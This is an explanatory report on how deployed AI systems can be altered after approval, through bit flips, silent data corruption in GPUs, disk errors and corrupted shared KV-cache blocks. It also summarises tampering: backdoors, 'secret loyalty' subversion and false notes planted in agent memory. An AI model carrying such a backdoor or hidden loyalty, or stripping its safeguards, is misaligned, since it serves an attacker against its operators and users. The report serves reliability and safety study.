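# Environmental threats to deployed AI systems: how data corruption, tampering and code changes can alter behaviour after goals are set

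## What counts as an environmental threat to a deployed AI system?

An environmental threat to a deployed AI system is anything in its surroundings that alters the system, and so its behaviour, after the developer has approved it. Examples include failing memory chips, botched software updates, intruders who edit files, and false notes that end up among the system's saved records. AI safety research deals mostly with the goals that a system picks up during training. But even if a system ships with the intended goals, the copy running in a data centre months later may no longer match the one the developer approved.

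Most widely used AI systems are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes a continuation piece by piece. The model is one of several parts that shape an answer, and each can change without the others.

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's support chat for a refund on tomorrow's flight. *Vesta* (2026) describes a large service as having a front-end scheduler and a collection of graphics processors (GPUs), divided into instances that each host their own copy of the model. The scheduler sends the traveller's request to one of these copies. A memory fault in that copy doesn't affect the others, so two travellers who ask the same question could be treated differently.

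The airline's application then puts other text before the question, starting with the system prompt. This contains the operator's standing instructions, such as to offer refunds only on tickets bought in the past 24 hours. The assistant may also be an agent, meaning a model that acts in repeated steps through tools, such as the booking database, and reads the result of each step before taking the next. If so, the application may add agent memory, which consists of notes, summaries and records from earlier steps or sessions. One note might record that this traveller holds a flexible ticket, and it would reach the model by the same route if it were false.

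The next component is the serving software, which loads a model, routes requests to it and turns its outputs into text or actions. *LLM-Emu* (2026) places this layer between the web interface and the GPU code, where it handles admission, scheduling, memory and output. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through vLLM, an open-source example. The software splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words, each with an ID number) and queues the request. It then repeatedly chooses which requests to work on, runs the model on them and adds the new token to each. A request finishes when the model produces an end marker, the answer reaches a length limit or a listed stop phrase appears.

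Running the model means passing the text through its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input into output. A large model has billions of weights. The serving software loads them into GPU memory when it starts, and a standard model uses all of them for every new token. Each pass produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and sampling settings determine how the software chooses among them. A low "temperature", for instance, favours the top-scoring token. These settings are part of the serving software, so changing them can alter a model's answers even when its weights are intact.

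To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, the software keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. It first fills the cache in one pass over the prompt, called prefill. The model then generates tokens one at a time, in a phase called decode, and rereads the cache at every step. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes decode as repeatedly scanning a growing record. *Vesta* reports a cache of about 10 GB for a single request of 64,000 tokens on a model called Hy3. Production services spread their caches over GPU memory and ordinary computer memory.

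The cache can also remain after the answer is finished, which is why *Simple is Better* (2026) calls serving "stateful". Every request to the airline's assistant opens with the same system prompt, so computing that opening once and reusing it saves work. Gordic explains that vLLM splits the opening into blocks of 16 tokens and looks up each block by a hash, a short fingerprint. The software computes the hash from the tokens and some metadata, not from the saved numbers, so the lookup still succeeds if a fault changes those numbers. The next traveller's request can then run on the damaged block.

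### Where the goal is

The airline wants an assistant that helps customers and keeps to the refund policy. In a conventional program, a programmer could point to the line of code or the setting that expresses that aim, such as one that fixes the refund window at 24 hours, but nobody can do this with a trained model. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that an ordinary program does things because a human specifically programmed them in, whereas generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with advanced models, draws the same contrast between explicit instructions and behaviour learned from patterns in data.

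Some experimental evidence suggests that goal-related information is spread across several layers of a model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on a grid with a target square. It used probes, which are small networks used to read a given fact from a larger model's internal activity. Probes found information about the target's location as early as layer 7, did best at layer 15, and did worse again by layer 23. A target's location is only one simple ingredient of a goal, much less than a disposition to reach the target, and a successful probe does not prove that the model uses that information.

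The parts around the model, by contrast, are conventional software and text. The system prompt comes closest to a written goal, since it states in plain language what the operator wants. Serving software also contains single bits with a definite meaning. Gordic describes a feature that forces a model's output into a fixed format by keeping a string of bits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A 1 permits the token and a 0 rules it out, whatever score the model gave it. A switch that turns a safety filter on or off would be an even simpler example.

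### A grid of causes

The literature briefly discusses the idea that a stray physical event might make a safe AI system dangerous. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy classified dangerous systems by what made them dangerous and whether this happened before or after deployment. He listed three external causes (deliberate action, design mistakes and the system's environment) and one internal cause, self-modification. The four causes and two stages give eight categories.

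| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | (a) military or criminal design; sabotage by an insider | (c) bugs; goals that do not match human values | (e) a complete system from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | (g) a self-improving system that develops its own goals |
| After deployment | (b) hacking; false information; harmful orders | (d) undetected bugs; misunderstood commands | (f) bits flipped by faulty hardware or cosmic rays | (h) a superhuman system that strips out its safeguards |

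Yampolskiy covers cell (f) in a single paragraph. He writes that manufacturing defects and cosmic rays occasionally flip individual bits in hardware, much as mutations alter living organisms. He then supposes a system with "a single flag bit responsible for its friendly nature", which would become unfriendly if that bit flipped. He considers this highly unlikely, but wants designers to consider and address it because its probability is not zero.

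This thought experiment is sound, but its conclusion depends on the system having such a flag. A conventional program might have one, but nothing in a language model's weights is known to correspond to one. That doesn't settle whether a small error could reverse a model's goal in some other way.

Deliberate attacks belong in a different part of the grid. Cell (b) includes hacking a deployed system. It also includes a case similar to the flag bit, in which a sign is reversed in the system's fitness function, the formula that scores how well it is doing. A system meant to cure cancer would then try to maximise the number of cases. Yampolskiy considered purposeful malice the most dangerous cause and the hardest to defend against. He also conceded that real cases are less clear-cut than the grid.

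From here on, "environmental threat" covers both accidental and deliberate alterations to an AI system after deployment: the whole of cell (f), the tampering in cell (b), and faulty changes that someone makes after release. It excludes bugs that were already present when the developer approved the system and training data that an attacker poisoned beforehand. The term covers both accidents and attacks because a flipped bit in a weight has the same effect on the arithmetic whether a cosmic ray or an intruder flipped it, and an operator who finds a mismatch may not know which it was. However, random faults land anywhere, while an attacker can search for the place that does the most damage, so the odds for one are a poor guide to the odds for the other.

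Later users of the grid have had trouble with its environmental column. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, a 2019 paper that applied the grid to machine learning, notes that the grid aims to cover every path to a dangerous system regardless of likelihood or severity. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) started from the grid to classify the causes of risk in a database that now holds 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. They first treated "environmental" as a kind of intent, but their coders only used the label to record that nobody had acted, so the team moved it to the question of who or what caused the risk. In the next round they cut each question to two main answers plus "Other", which removed the environmental category. "Other" now covers interactions between humans and AI, and causes that a source leaves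 ambiguous or unspecified, neither of which describes a cosmic ray.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, automatically classifies its records using the repository's scheme. It attributes 699 incidents to AI, 281 to humans and 8 to anything else. The last figure is weak evidence that hardware faults are harmless, because a fault that raises no error can go unnoticed and unreported.

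### Integrity, sabotage, subversion and drift

Information security has long worked with three properties: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), availability (systems stay up) and integrity. Banerjee and Aarne apply integrity to AI. They say a system has integrity if it is free from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour, and they include the model's weights, its training data and the infrastructure that runs it. They are concerned with adversaries, so a definition that also covers accidents has to be slightly wider: a system has integrity if its data, code and weights have not changed through a fault or without authority.

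They divide attacks on integrity by what the attacker wants. Sabotage makes a model worse at its task, for example by making it less intelligent or slower to run, while subversion makes it serve someone else's ends. The mildest form of subversion they describe is a steady political slant, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the planted behaviour appears only under a particular trigger or condition. The most extreme form is what they call a secret loyalty, in which the model works for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. They rank direct edits to the weights below poisoned training data as a route to either sabotage or subversion, because they expect such edits to be easier to detect.

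Integrity concerns what is stored, while drift is a lasting change in what a deployed system does or pursues, measured against the version its developer approved. Either can occur without the other. A flipped bit might change one weight by less than one per cent and leave every answer the same, which is a loss of integrity without drift. An airline employee with full authority might rewrite the system prompt so that the assistant discourages valid refund claims. The assistant has then drifted from what the developer approved, even though no one has made an unauthorised change.

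How long a change lasts depends on where it occurs. A wrong value in a temporary calculation normally affects only the current answer, unless the software caches the result or the agent saves it as a note. A flipped bit in the GPU's copy of the weights persists until the software reloads them. If the weights file on disk is corrupt, reloading brings the error back. A damaged cache block does harm until the software discards it, and a false note in agent memory can keep influencing the agent until somebody deletes it.

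The baseline must also be chosen carefully, because deployment is rarely a single event. Slattery and colleagues point out that developers now deploy, monitor, retrain and update models in continuous cycles. Each approved version becomes the new baseline.

Engineers use the phrase "data drift" for a different problem, in which a model's circumstances change but the model stays the same. If an airline's usual customers were holidaymakers and a new route brings in business travellers with different problems, its assistant may do badly even though its weights, code and instructions are exactly as approved. Slattery and colleagues classify this kind of failure under lack of robustness, as trouble with conditions not anticipated in training. Restoring a clean copy can fix an altered model, but it doesn't fix data drift, which calls for new training or new instructions.

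### Broken, weaker, or working towards something else

An alteration that does change behaviour can cause obvious failure, reduced competence, or coherent behaviour directed at something else. In the first case, the airline's assistant might start producing gibberish or crash, and somebody will notice within minutes. In the second, it might still answer politely but misread dates and misquote the policy more often than before. In the third, it might remain fluent, accurate and good with the booking system while steering customers to a fraudulent payment page. The worry about altered goals concerns this third case.

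*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguished two ways that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward, can fail in a new environment. It can fail to do anything sensible, or it can keep its skills and pursue the wrong goal, as when an agent still avoids obstacles but navigates to the wrong place. The paper suggested that the second kind of failure might be more dangerous, since the agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) added a stricter test, in which the model must still be capable of achieving the intended goal but behave in a way that fits a different goal and not the intended one. A model that could no longer do the intended task would count as a failure of capability. Both papers studied changes to the environment and not to the model, so their definitions can be applied to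 altered models, but they provide no evidence about how such models behave.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure part of the difference. They give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, ranging from 0 if every mistake is consistent to 1 if none are. Models that nobody had tampered with, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. One strange answer from a deployed model is therefore poor evidence that it has been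 altered.

Consistent behaviour alone does not establish a new goal either. A damaged model that answers "A" to every question is biased, but it isn't pursuing anything. To count as coherent behaviour directed at something else, an altered model's behaviour has to be explained by a goal that the model is still capable enough to pursue. A model that has lost only its habit of refusing dangerous requests is harder to classify. It has no new goal of its own, but it is closer to the third outcome than to the second because it is still capable and now serves purposes that its developer ruled out.

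Sabotage usually aims to make a system fail or perform less competently, while subversion usually aims to redirect it. Both terms describe the attacker's intent, but the effect can be different, as when a clumsy attempt at subversion simply breaks the model.

### One number in sixteen bits

What a single flipped bit does to a stored number depends heavily on which bit it is. Many models store their weights in a format called BF16, which uses 16 bits per number. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, set out the layout: one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that together give a whole number *e*, and seven fraction bits *m*. The value is

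$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times 1.m$$

where 1.*m* is a binary number between 1 and 2. Take a weight of 0.015625, which is 2 to the power −6. Its sign bit is 0, its exponent field holds 121 (in binary, 01111001), and its fraction bits are all 0.

| Flipped bit | New value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.015625 | same size, opposite sign |
| Top fraction bit | 0.0234375 | half as large again |
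| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.01575 | less than 1% larger |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0078125 | halved |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 8.5 × 10⁻²² | practically zero |
| Top exponent bit | about 5.3 × 10³⁶ | multiplied by 2¹²⁸ |

The last row follows from the formula. The top exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it raises the exponent field from 121 to 249. Subtracting 127 gives an exponent of 122, so the new value is 2 to the power 122.

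Only one of the sixteen possible flips makes this number enormous. Seven fall in the fraction and change it by at most half. Of the eight exponent bits, five currently hold a 1, and flipping any of those shrinks the number. Flipping either of the two smaller zeros multiplies it by 4 or by 16. The remaining zero, in the highest exponent bit, is the dangerous one. That bit is dangerous for nearly every weight, because it is 0 in any number smaller than 2 in size, and flipping it to 1 raises the exponent. For numbers from 1 up to 2, the exponent field becomes 255, which the format reserves for infinity and for results that are not numbers. In tests on language models, *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) ranked BF16 last among the formats it compared for recovery from bit flips, and attributed this to the large exponent field.

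Flipping the sign bit of a weight looks most like the reversal that Yampolskiy imagined for a fitness function, but it changes only one number among billions, while his would reverse the whole objective.

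## How often does hardware corrupt data by accident?

Yampolskiy's cosmic ray is one of several things that can corrupt a value in a computer. A particle passes through a chip and leaves behind electric charge that turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a transient fault because the chip is unharmed and the wrong value lasts only until something overwrites it. Radiation may not be the usual cause of corruption. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024) describe it as rare. They think the more likely cause is charge leaking from one memory cell into its neighbour, especially at extreme temperatures or when a program uses the memory intensively.

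Other faults stay in the chip. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) trace them in *LLM-PRISM* to manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. Each circuit in a processor has to settle on its result before the next tick of the clock. Wear often delays that result as transistors and wires degrade, until eventually the next circuit picks up a wrong value. Whether that happens at a given moment can depend on the voltage, clock speed and temperature, so a degraded chip may compute correctly for hours and then make an error.

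Silent data corruption is a wrong stored or computed value that triggers no error signal. It can come from a particle strike, which corrupts one value once, or from a worn multiplier, which can keep corrupting values for months.

### How error-correcting memory works, and where it fails

The main defence is an error-correcting code (ECC), a set of extra stored bits that let memory repair some errors and detect others. The usual kind repairs any one wrong bit in a group of bits and detects any two.

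An extended Hamming code does this on a small scale, with four check bits for every four bits of data. Suppose the memory has to store the number eleven, which is 1011 in binary. The code lays out seven numbered positions, with the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit looks after a group:

- Group 1 contains positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Group 2 contains positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
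- Group 4 contains positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The memory controller sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s. For 1011, the check bits are 0, 1 and 0, and the seven positions hold 0110011. An eighth bit makes the total number of 1s even. The first seven bits already contain four 1s, so the eighth bit is 0.

When a program reads the number back, the controller counts the ones in each group again. The groups overlap so that, if a single bit has flipped, the numbers of the groups with odd counts add up to its position. For example, position 5 belongs only to groups 1 and 4, so if that bit flips, those two groups have odd counts.

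| Positions flipped | Bits read back | Groups with an odd count | Total of all eight bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0110011 0 | none | even | returns 1011 |
| 5 | 0110111 0 | 1 and 4 | odd | flips position 5 back and returns 1011 |
| 5 and 6 | 0110101 0 | 1 and 2 | even | reports an error it cannot repair |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 0110100 0 | 4 | odd | flips position 4 and returns 1100 |

With two flips, the total is even but some groups are odd. No single flip can produce that combination, so the controller detects the error but cannot locate it. Three flips produce the same pattern as one flip in position 4, so the controller changes a correct check bit and returns 1100, which is twelve, without warning. Four flips in the right places turn one valid word into another, which passes every check.

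Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits. Sixty-four data bits need eight check bits, or one check byte for every eight bytes of data. One check byte is not quite enough for 16 bytes, because 128 data bits need nine check bits to correct every single flip and detect every double flip. With only eight, the code can still correct any single flip, but some double flips will look like single ones and be "corrected" wrongly.

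*Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* describes tests of a GPU's memory in a beam of neutrons and reports that multi-bit errors clustered together, probably because of how the memory is built. If bit flips were independent, three in one word would almost never happen. Error-correcting codes designed around the clusters cut the estimated risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with the standard code. Attackers can also cause several flips on purpose, as a later section explains.

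A bigger limitation is that ECC protects data only while it is in memory. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that ECC can't catch errors made during computation or on unprotected communication paths. If a faulty circuit produces twelve when the answer is eleven, the memory stores twelve with valid check bits.

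### What the memory logs show

GPUs can log each error that ECC corrects or detects, and supercomputer centres have collected these logs for years. Oles and colleagues studied Summit, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,756 GPUs, from January 2020 to May 2022. They found 295 double-bit errors, which ECC detects but can't repair. That is one every 70.7 hours across the whole machine, or about one per GPU every 220 years. The average is misleading, though, because only 112 GPUs had any double-bit errors, and the worst one accounted for a tenth of the total. A GPU that had one such error often had another within a day.

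Memory error rates vary widely between machines. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, compared three supercomputers (Delta, Polaris and Perlmutter) using 67.77 million GPU-hours of records from 10,693 GPUs. About 4.7% of the GPUs on Delta and Perlmutter had single-bit errors (Polaris didn't record them), and fewer than 0.53% of the GPUs on each machine had double-bit errors. The rate of double-bit errors on Polaris was more than 2,500 times that on Delta. Errors also came in bursts. Perlmutter logged 1.4 million single-bit errors on one day in August 2023, a fifth of its total for the study.

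Heat does not seem to be strongly linked to hardware errors. On Summit, double-bit errors were associated with high and fluctuating power use but not significantly with higher temperatures. Zhu and colleagues found no strong link between errors and temperature, power or utilisation on their three machines. Neither result rules out damage from heat beyond these centres' operating range.

A double-bit error normally stops the program, so a deployed model crashes and restarts rather than drifting. Newer GPUs limit the disruption by swapping a faulty row of memory for a spare one and shutting down only the programs that were using it. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) followed 1,168 GPUs on Delta for 855 days and found that such mechanisms reduced the effect on applications in 70.6% of cases. In one case where containment failed,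 the memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring triggered a reset. They also found that memory went over 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware.

All these figures cover only errors that ECC detected. If three bits flipped and ECC repaired them wrongly, as in the table, the system would log a successful single-bit correction.

### Processors that compute wrong answers

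In 2021, papers by engineers at Google and Meta drew wide attention to silent corruption. They described ordinary data-centre processors that seemed healthy but got some calculations wrong. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives Meta's figure as roughly one affected machine in 1,000, which is far more than would be expected if cosmic rays were the main cause. The figure counts machines with a lasting problem, not isolated bit flips.

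Training large language models then exposed the same problem in GPUs. A training run links thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so one faulty chip can contaminate the entire model. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs and attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) gives the same share, 1.4%, and attributes the corruption to faults in logic that the hardware's protection doesn't cover. Google reported a silent corruption event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

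The problem was worse in a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that bad numerical values or silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. The team traced all 37 to seven host machines, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

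Interruptions are a poor measure of corruption, however, because a job can keep running with wrong numbers. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, looked for the errors directly, using a detector that ran inside training jobs at ByteDance. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later. The detector compares compact fingerprints of the original and recomputed results, and uses checksums to test a sample of the large matrix multiplications. In 35 million GPU-hours it found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, and only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure.

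All 18 cases recurred on the same GPU, after anywhere from a few seconds to several days. The fingerprint comparison should also catch a one-off bit flip, since it only requires two versions of a result to differ. It found none, which is decent evidence that defective chips cause more silent corruption than particle strikes do, at least in this kind of work. The count is a minimum, because some operations had no check and other methods later found one more faulty GPU.

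These defects can be very hard to reproduce. On one GPU, Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times and only one run went wrong. They repeated the suspect multiplication 920,000 times. The right answer was about −8.6 × 10²⁰, but the chip occasionally returned something near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. On another GPU, the fault lay in a single matrix unit, and the vector circuits beside it did the same calculations correctly. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, caught only two of eight machines known to be faulty. One GPU passed every test after a reboot, but the fault came back a month later.

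In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of them. Another quarter failed within two months, another 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% at around a year. The vendor's explanation was that sustained heavy computation gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

Standard monitoring also gave no warning. Zheng and colleagues found no relation between silent errors and ECC counts, and nothing unusual in the chips' clock speeds or temperatures. When they reran the workloads that had exposed each fault, some GPUs produced errors every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Some produced errors only for particular operations, number formats or input ranges.

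The two ByteDance studies disagree about memory. Zheng and colleagues say that ECC protects it and that it isn't a source of silent corruption. But in one incident, Lei and colleagues found a single flipped bit in GPU memory that ECC should have repaired and didn't, perhaps because the protection had failed. One case doesn't show that this is common, but an operator can't treat a clean ECC log as proof that the weights are intact.

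### From training clusters to deployed models

Dividing each fleet's running time by the errors it recorded puts the figures on one scale.

| Fleet | Running time (GPU-hours) | Errors counted | GPU-hours per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | about 580 million | 295 double-bit memory errors | 2.0 million |
| Delta, in the study by Zhu and colleagues | 7.3 million | 2 double-bit error events | 3.7 million |
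| Meta's Llama 3 training | about 21 million | 6 interruptions from silent corruption | 3.5 million |
| ByteDance training | 35 million | 18 silent incidents | 1.9 million |

The rows agree partly by luck, since they count different things and Polaris would have looked much worse than Delta. Still, they suggest, as a rough estimate, that a typical GPU would run for centuries between errors of either kind, while a large fleet would have one every few days or weeks.

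The first two fleets did scientific computing and the others trained models; none served a model to the public. Corruption during training happens before the developer approves anything, so it isn't drift in the sense used here. The figures are still relevant because deployed models run on the same kinds of chip. If ByteDance's rate carried over unchanged, a copy of a model on eight GPUs would have a silent incident about once in 28 years, and a service with 10,000 GPUs would have about 45 a year.

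It may well not carry over unchanged. Serving a model involves different operations from training it, so a defect that depends on particular operations and values may never appear during serving, or may appear more often. Zheng and colleagues also expect the timing of failures to vary with GPU generation, cooling and workload intensity.

Faulty chips are probably harder to detect in deployment than in training. Engineers who train a model watch its loss, a running measure of its error, and a sudden spike can reveal a faulty chip, but a deployed model has no such measure. Twelve of the 18 incidents at ByteDance were detected because training repeats some of its own calculations, which doesn't ordinarily happen in deployment. A defective GPU might therefore stay in use for longer, although it would affect only the users of one copy of the model.

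The weights file can also be corrupted on disk. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a six-month test in 2007 in which CERN, the European physics laboratory, wrote about 97 petabytes to 3,000 machines and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted. At that rate a one-terabyte file would lose about 1,200 bytes on average, though most copies would lose nothing, since the errors occurred on only 100 machines. A later study of 1.53 million disk drives over 41 months recorded more than 400,000 cases in which data no longer matched their checksum. The storage controllers missed 30,000 of these, and only a routine scan of the disks found them. Both studies are old, but the remedy is still to reread the file and compare it with a known checksum.

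### Machine learning in orbit

Particle strikes matter much more above the atmosphere. *Machine Learning in Space* (Lange, Fontana and colleagues, 2024) reviews the use of machine learning aboard satellites to sort images, look for faults in the spacecraft or help avoid collisions. The radiation in orbit comes from the Sun, from outside the solar system and from belts of charged particles around the Earth. It can flip bits, interrupt a chip's operation or cause currents strong enough to burn out a circuit.

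A data recorder on NASA's OrbView-2 mission had more than 200 bit flips a day. On Delta, 71% of days passed without a single-bit error on any of 849 GPUs. Small satellites often carry ordinary commercial chips because they are cheaper and sometimes faster than radiation-hardened ones. One such chip, Nvidia's Jetson Nano, is expected to last at most two years in low Earth orbit. Altenbernd and colleagues note that radiation will become a larger concern if companies carry out proposals to put data centres in space.

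Research on satellite models has mostly ignored the problem. Of 63 papers that Lange and colleagues examined, 29 never mention radiation and only three tested a way to make a model more robust to conditions in space. Seven evaluated models in orbit, but good performance there doesn't show whether a model met few faults or tolerated many. When Lange and colleagues simulated radiation faults in cloud-detection models, not every fault was as devastating as some earlier work had claimed.

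## What do random errors do to a model's behaviour?

Hardware logs record how often errors occur but seldom how they affect a model's answers, so researchers study the effects by fault injection, in which they deliberately flip a bit while a model is running and compare its output with that of a clean run. Most random flips change nothing that a user would notice. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) injected more than 13 million faults into several language models. Performance fell by 2.28% on average, and by at most 13.09% in any setting they tested.

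### Why most flips disappear

A language model's arithmetic consists mostly of long sums. To compute one number inside a layer, the GPU multiplies each of thousands of inputs by its own weight and adds up the products. In Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, one such sum has 3,072 products. If they are all about the same size and have random signs, their sum will typically be about 55 times as large as one product (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072).

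In a sum of 3,072 products of weights and inputs, flipping a fraction bit in one weight changes its product by at most half, which is less than 1% of the sum. Flipping the sign bit changes the sum by twice the product, or about 4%. Flipping the top exponent bit in BF16 can multiply the product by 2^128, which makes the other 3,071 products negligible.

The rest of the model can then weaken the smaller errors. Each layer adds its result to a running total from the layers before it, which dilutes the error, and normalisation steps rescale the numbers. *Not All Errors Are Equal* tested this by injecting faults into one layer at a time while Phi answered school science questions. Accuracy was between 81.3% and 82.2% when the fault was in any of the first 29 layers, and about 80% when it was in one of the last three, which have few or no layers after them to weaken the error.

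An error's position within a layer made a bigger difference. Steps that expand a list of numbers into a longer one spread an error thinly, while steps that compress the list again concentrate it. Faults in the compressing step of the last layer cut Phi's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 76.8%.

Some faults also land in parts of the model that are not in use. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, and activates only a few for each token. In the same study, only 20–30% of the experts in a larger Phi model were active during the tests, and weight faults harmed it less than they harmed the ordinary version. A single error in the router, the small component that picks the experts, can still send text to the wrong ones. But the router contains less than 0.1% of the weights, so a random flip seldom hits it.

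Finally, the software picks a token. If it always picks the one with the highest score, an error that shifts every score slightly has no effect unless it changes which token scores highest.

### When a number becomes enormous

Flips of the top exponent bit are the main exception to this resilience. On the yes-or-no questions, they reduced Phi's accuracy to 62.8%, while flips in every other position left it above 80%. Those tests used float16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits, compared with eight in BF16. Flipping the top exponent bit in float16 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, far less than in BF16. The weight of 0.015625 from the earlier example would become 1,024. Weights stored as small integers were the most resilient in the study's comparison. They have no exponent, so even the worst flip leaves a weight within its usual range.

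An enormous number produces gibberish partly because normalisation, which reduces small errors, makes this one worse. Normalisation divides a list of numbers by their typical size. One extremely large number inflates that size, so the division shrinks all the others almost to zero and erases what the model had computed about the text. A damaged weight does this at every token, which may be why broken models so often repeat themselves. If the number overflows to infinity, later calculations can produce "not a number" (NaN) values.

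Random errors also commonly crash the program, which studies miss if they flip bits only in weights and intermediate results. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked at the level of single GPU instructions, flipping bits in registers, the small stores that hold the numbers an instruction is using. Many registers hold memory addresses, and a corrupted address can point outside the memory the program is allowed to use, which stops the program. If the wrong address is still within that memory, the program silently reads or overwrites the wrong data.

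One random fault led to a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs, averaged over six models with up to 3.2 billion weights. Eight faults did so in 85.6%. If each fault acts independently, the expected figure for eight is

$$1 - (1 - 0.217)^8 \approx 0.859$$

so the faults seem to do their damage separately and don't need to combine.

At most bit positions, crashes outnumbered silent errors, in which the output changes without a crash. Chai and colleagues counted a silent error if even one token differed, yet flips in the low-order bits caused one in fewer than 1% of runs. Flipping the top exponent bit caused silent errors in 23.4% of runs in GPT-2 and 24.2% in Llama 3.2. In one run, a value of about 0.2 became 6.8 × 10³⁷, and the error spread through later calculations. Flipping the adjacent sign bit had far less effect because later steps often masked the change.

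Average performance is a poor description of random damage. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), researchers flipped about three in every 10,000 of the bits that store a small model's weights. They ran the test 500 times, with a new random selection of bits each time. Most of the damaged models performed almost normally, but 26 of them (5.2%) failed catastrophically. In some of those failures, flipping just one of the selected bits reproduced the collapse.

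### Fluent answers with different content

A random error can have no effect, turn a model's output into gibberish, or leave the text fluent but change what it says. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) flipped each of the 16 bits of a BF16 number in the KV cache in turn while the model Qwen3-8B answered users' questions. The weights stayed intact. The output became incoherent in 176 of 2,400 trials, and 127 of those cases came from flipping the top exponent bit. Flips in 13 of the 16 positions (the sign bit, all seven fraction bits and the five lowest exponent bits) almost never produced incoherent text.

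Flips in those positions still changed many answers. Flipping even the lowest fraction bit, which alters a number by less than 1%, changed about a fifth of the responses. In one case, flipping a higher fraction bit changed an answer's examples of atoms from "Hydrogen" and "Helium" to "Hydrogen" and "Oxygen".

When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a small random error can reverse their order, so the model writes what would have been its second choice. The model then continues from the altered text, so one different word can lead to a different paragraph. That paragraph is still grammatical because the model still works.

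Standard test scores can hide these changes. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy scores sometimes made a model look resilient when its text had become markedly worse. Performance fell more on tasks that require a long answer than on multiple-choice questions, because an early error affects the text that follows. Step-by-step reasoning partly offset this, because a model could recover from a corrupted token before reaching its conclusion.

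In long answers, lasting damage to a weight did more harm than a passing error in a calculation. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, three models solved an average of 42.4% of a set of programming problems without faults. Calculation errors while the models read the prompt reduced this to 40.2%, and weight errors reduced it to 38.2%. The effect also depended on when the faults occurred. When the researchers injected 100 faults at each of a series of points in one maths solution, the faults did little harm at most points, but accuracy fell by up to 10% at two. They suspect that at such points the model settles on something, such as a number that it will use later. One model also sometimes switched from English to Chinese, both of which were prominent in its training data.

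### One flip in a shared cache block

A bit flip in a weight can affect every request to that copy of the model. One in the KV cache usually affects a single conversation, but it can affect many if it lands in a block they share, such as part of the airline's system prompt.

Nothing in normal operation repairs the damage. vLLM doesn't check the stored numbers when it reuses a block, and it never rewrites a full block. It discards the blocks that have gone unused for longest, so those holding a popular system prompt tend to stay. Requests with the same opening share one physical copy of the block, and the model rereads it for every new token, so each later request uses the flipped number. In 120 trials, Yamamoto and Matsuura found that outputs for requests with a different opening were unchanged. The effect on requests that used the damaged block had not faded after 100 in a row.

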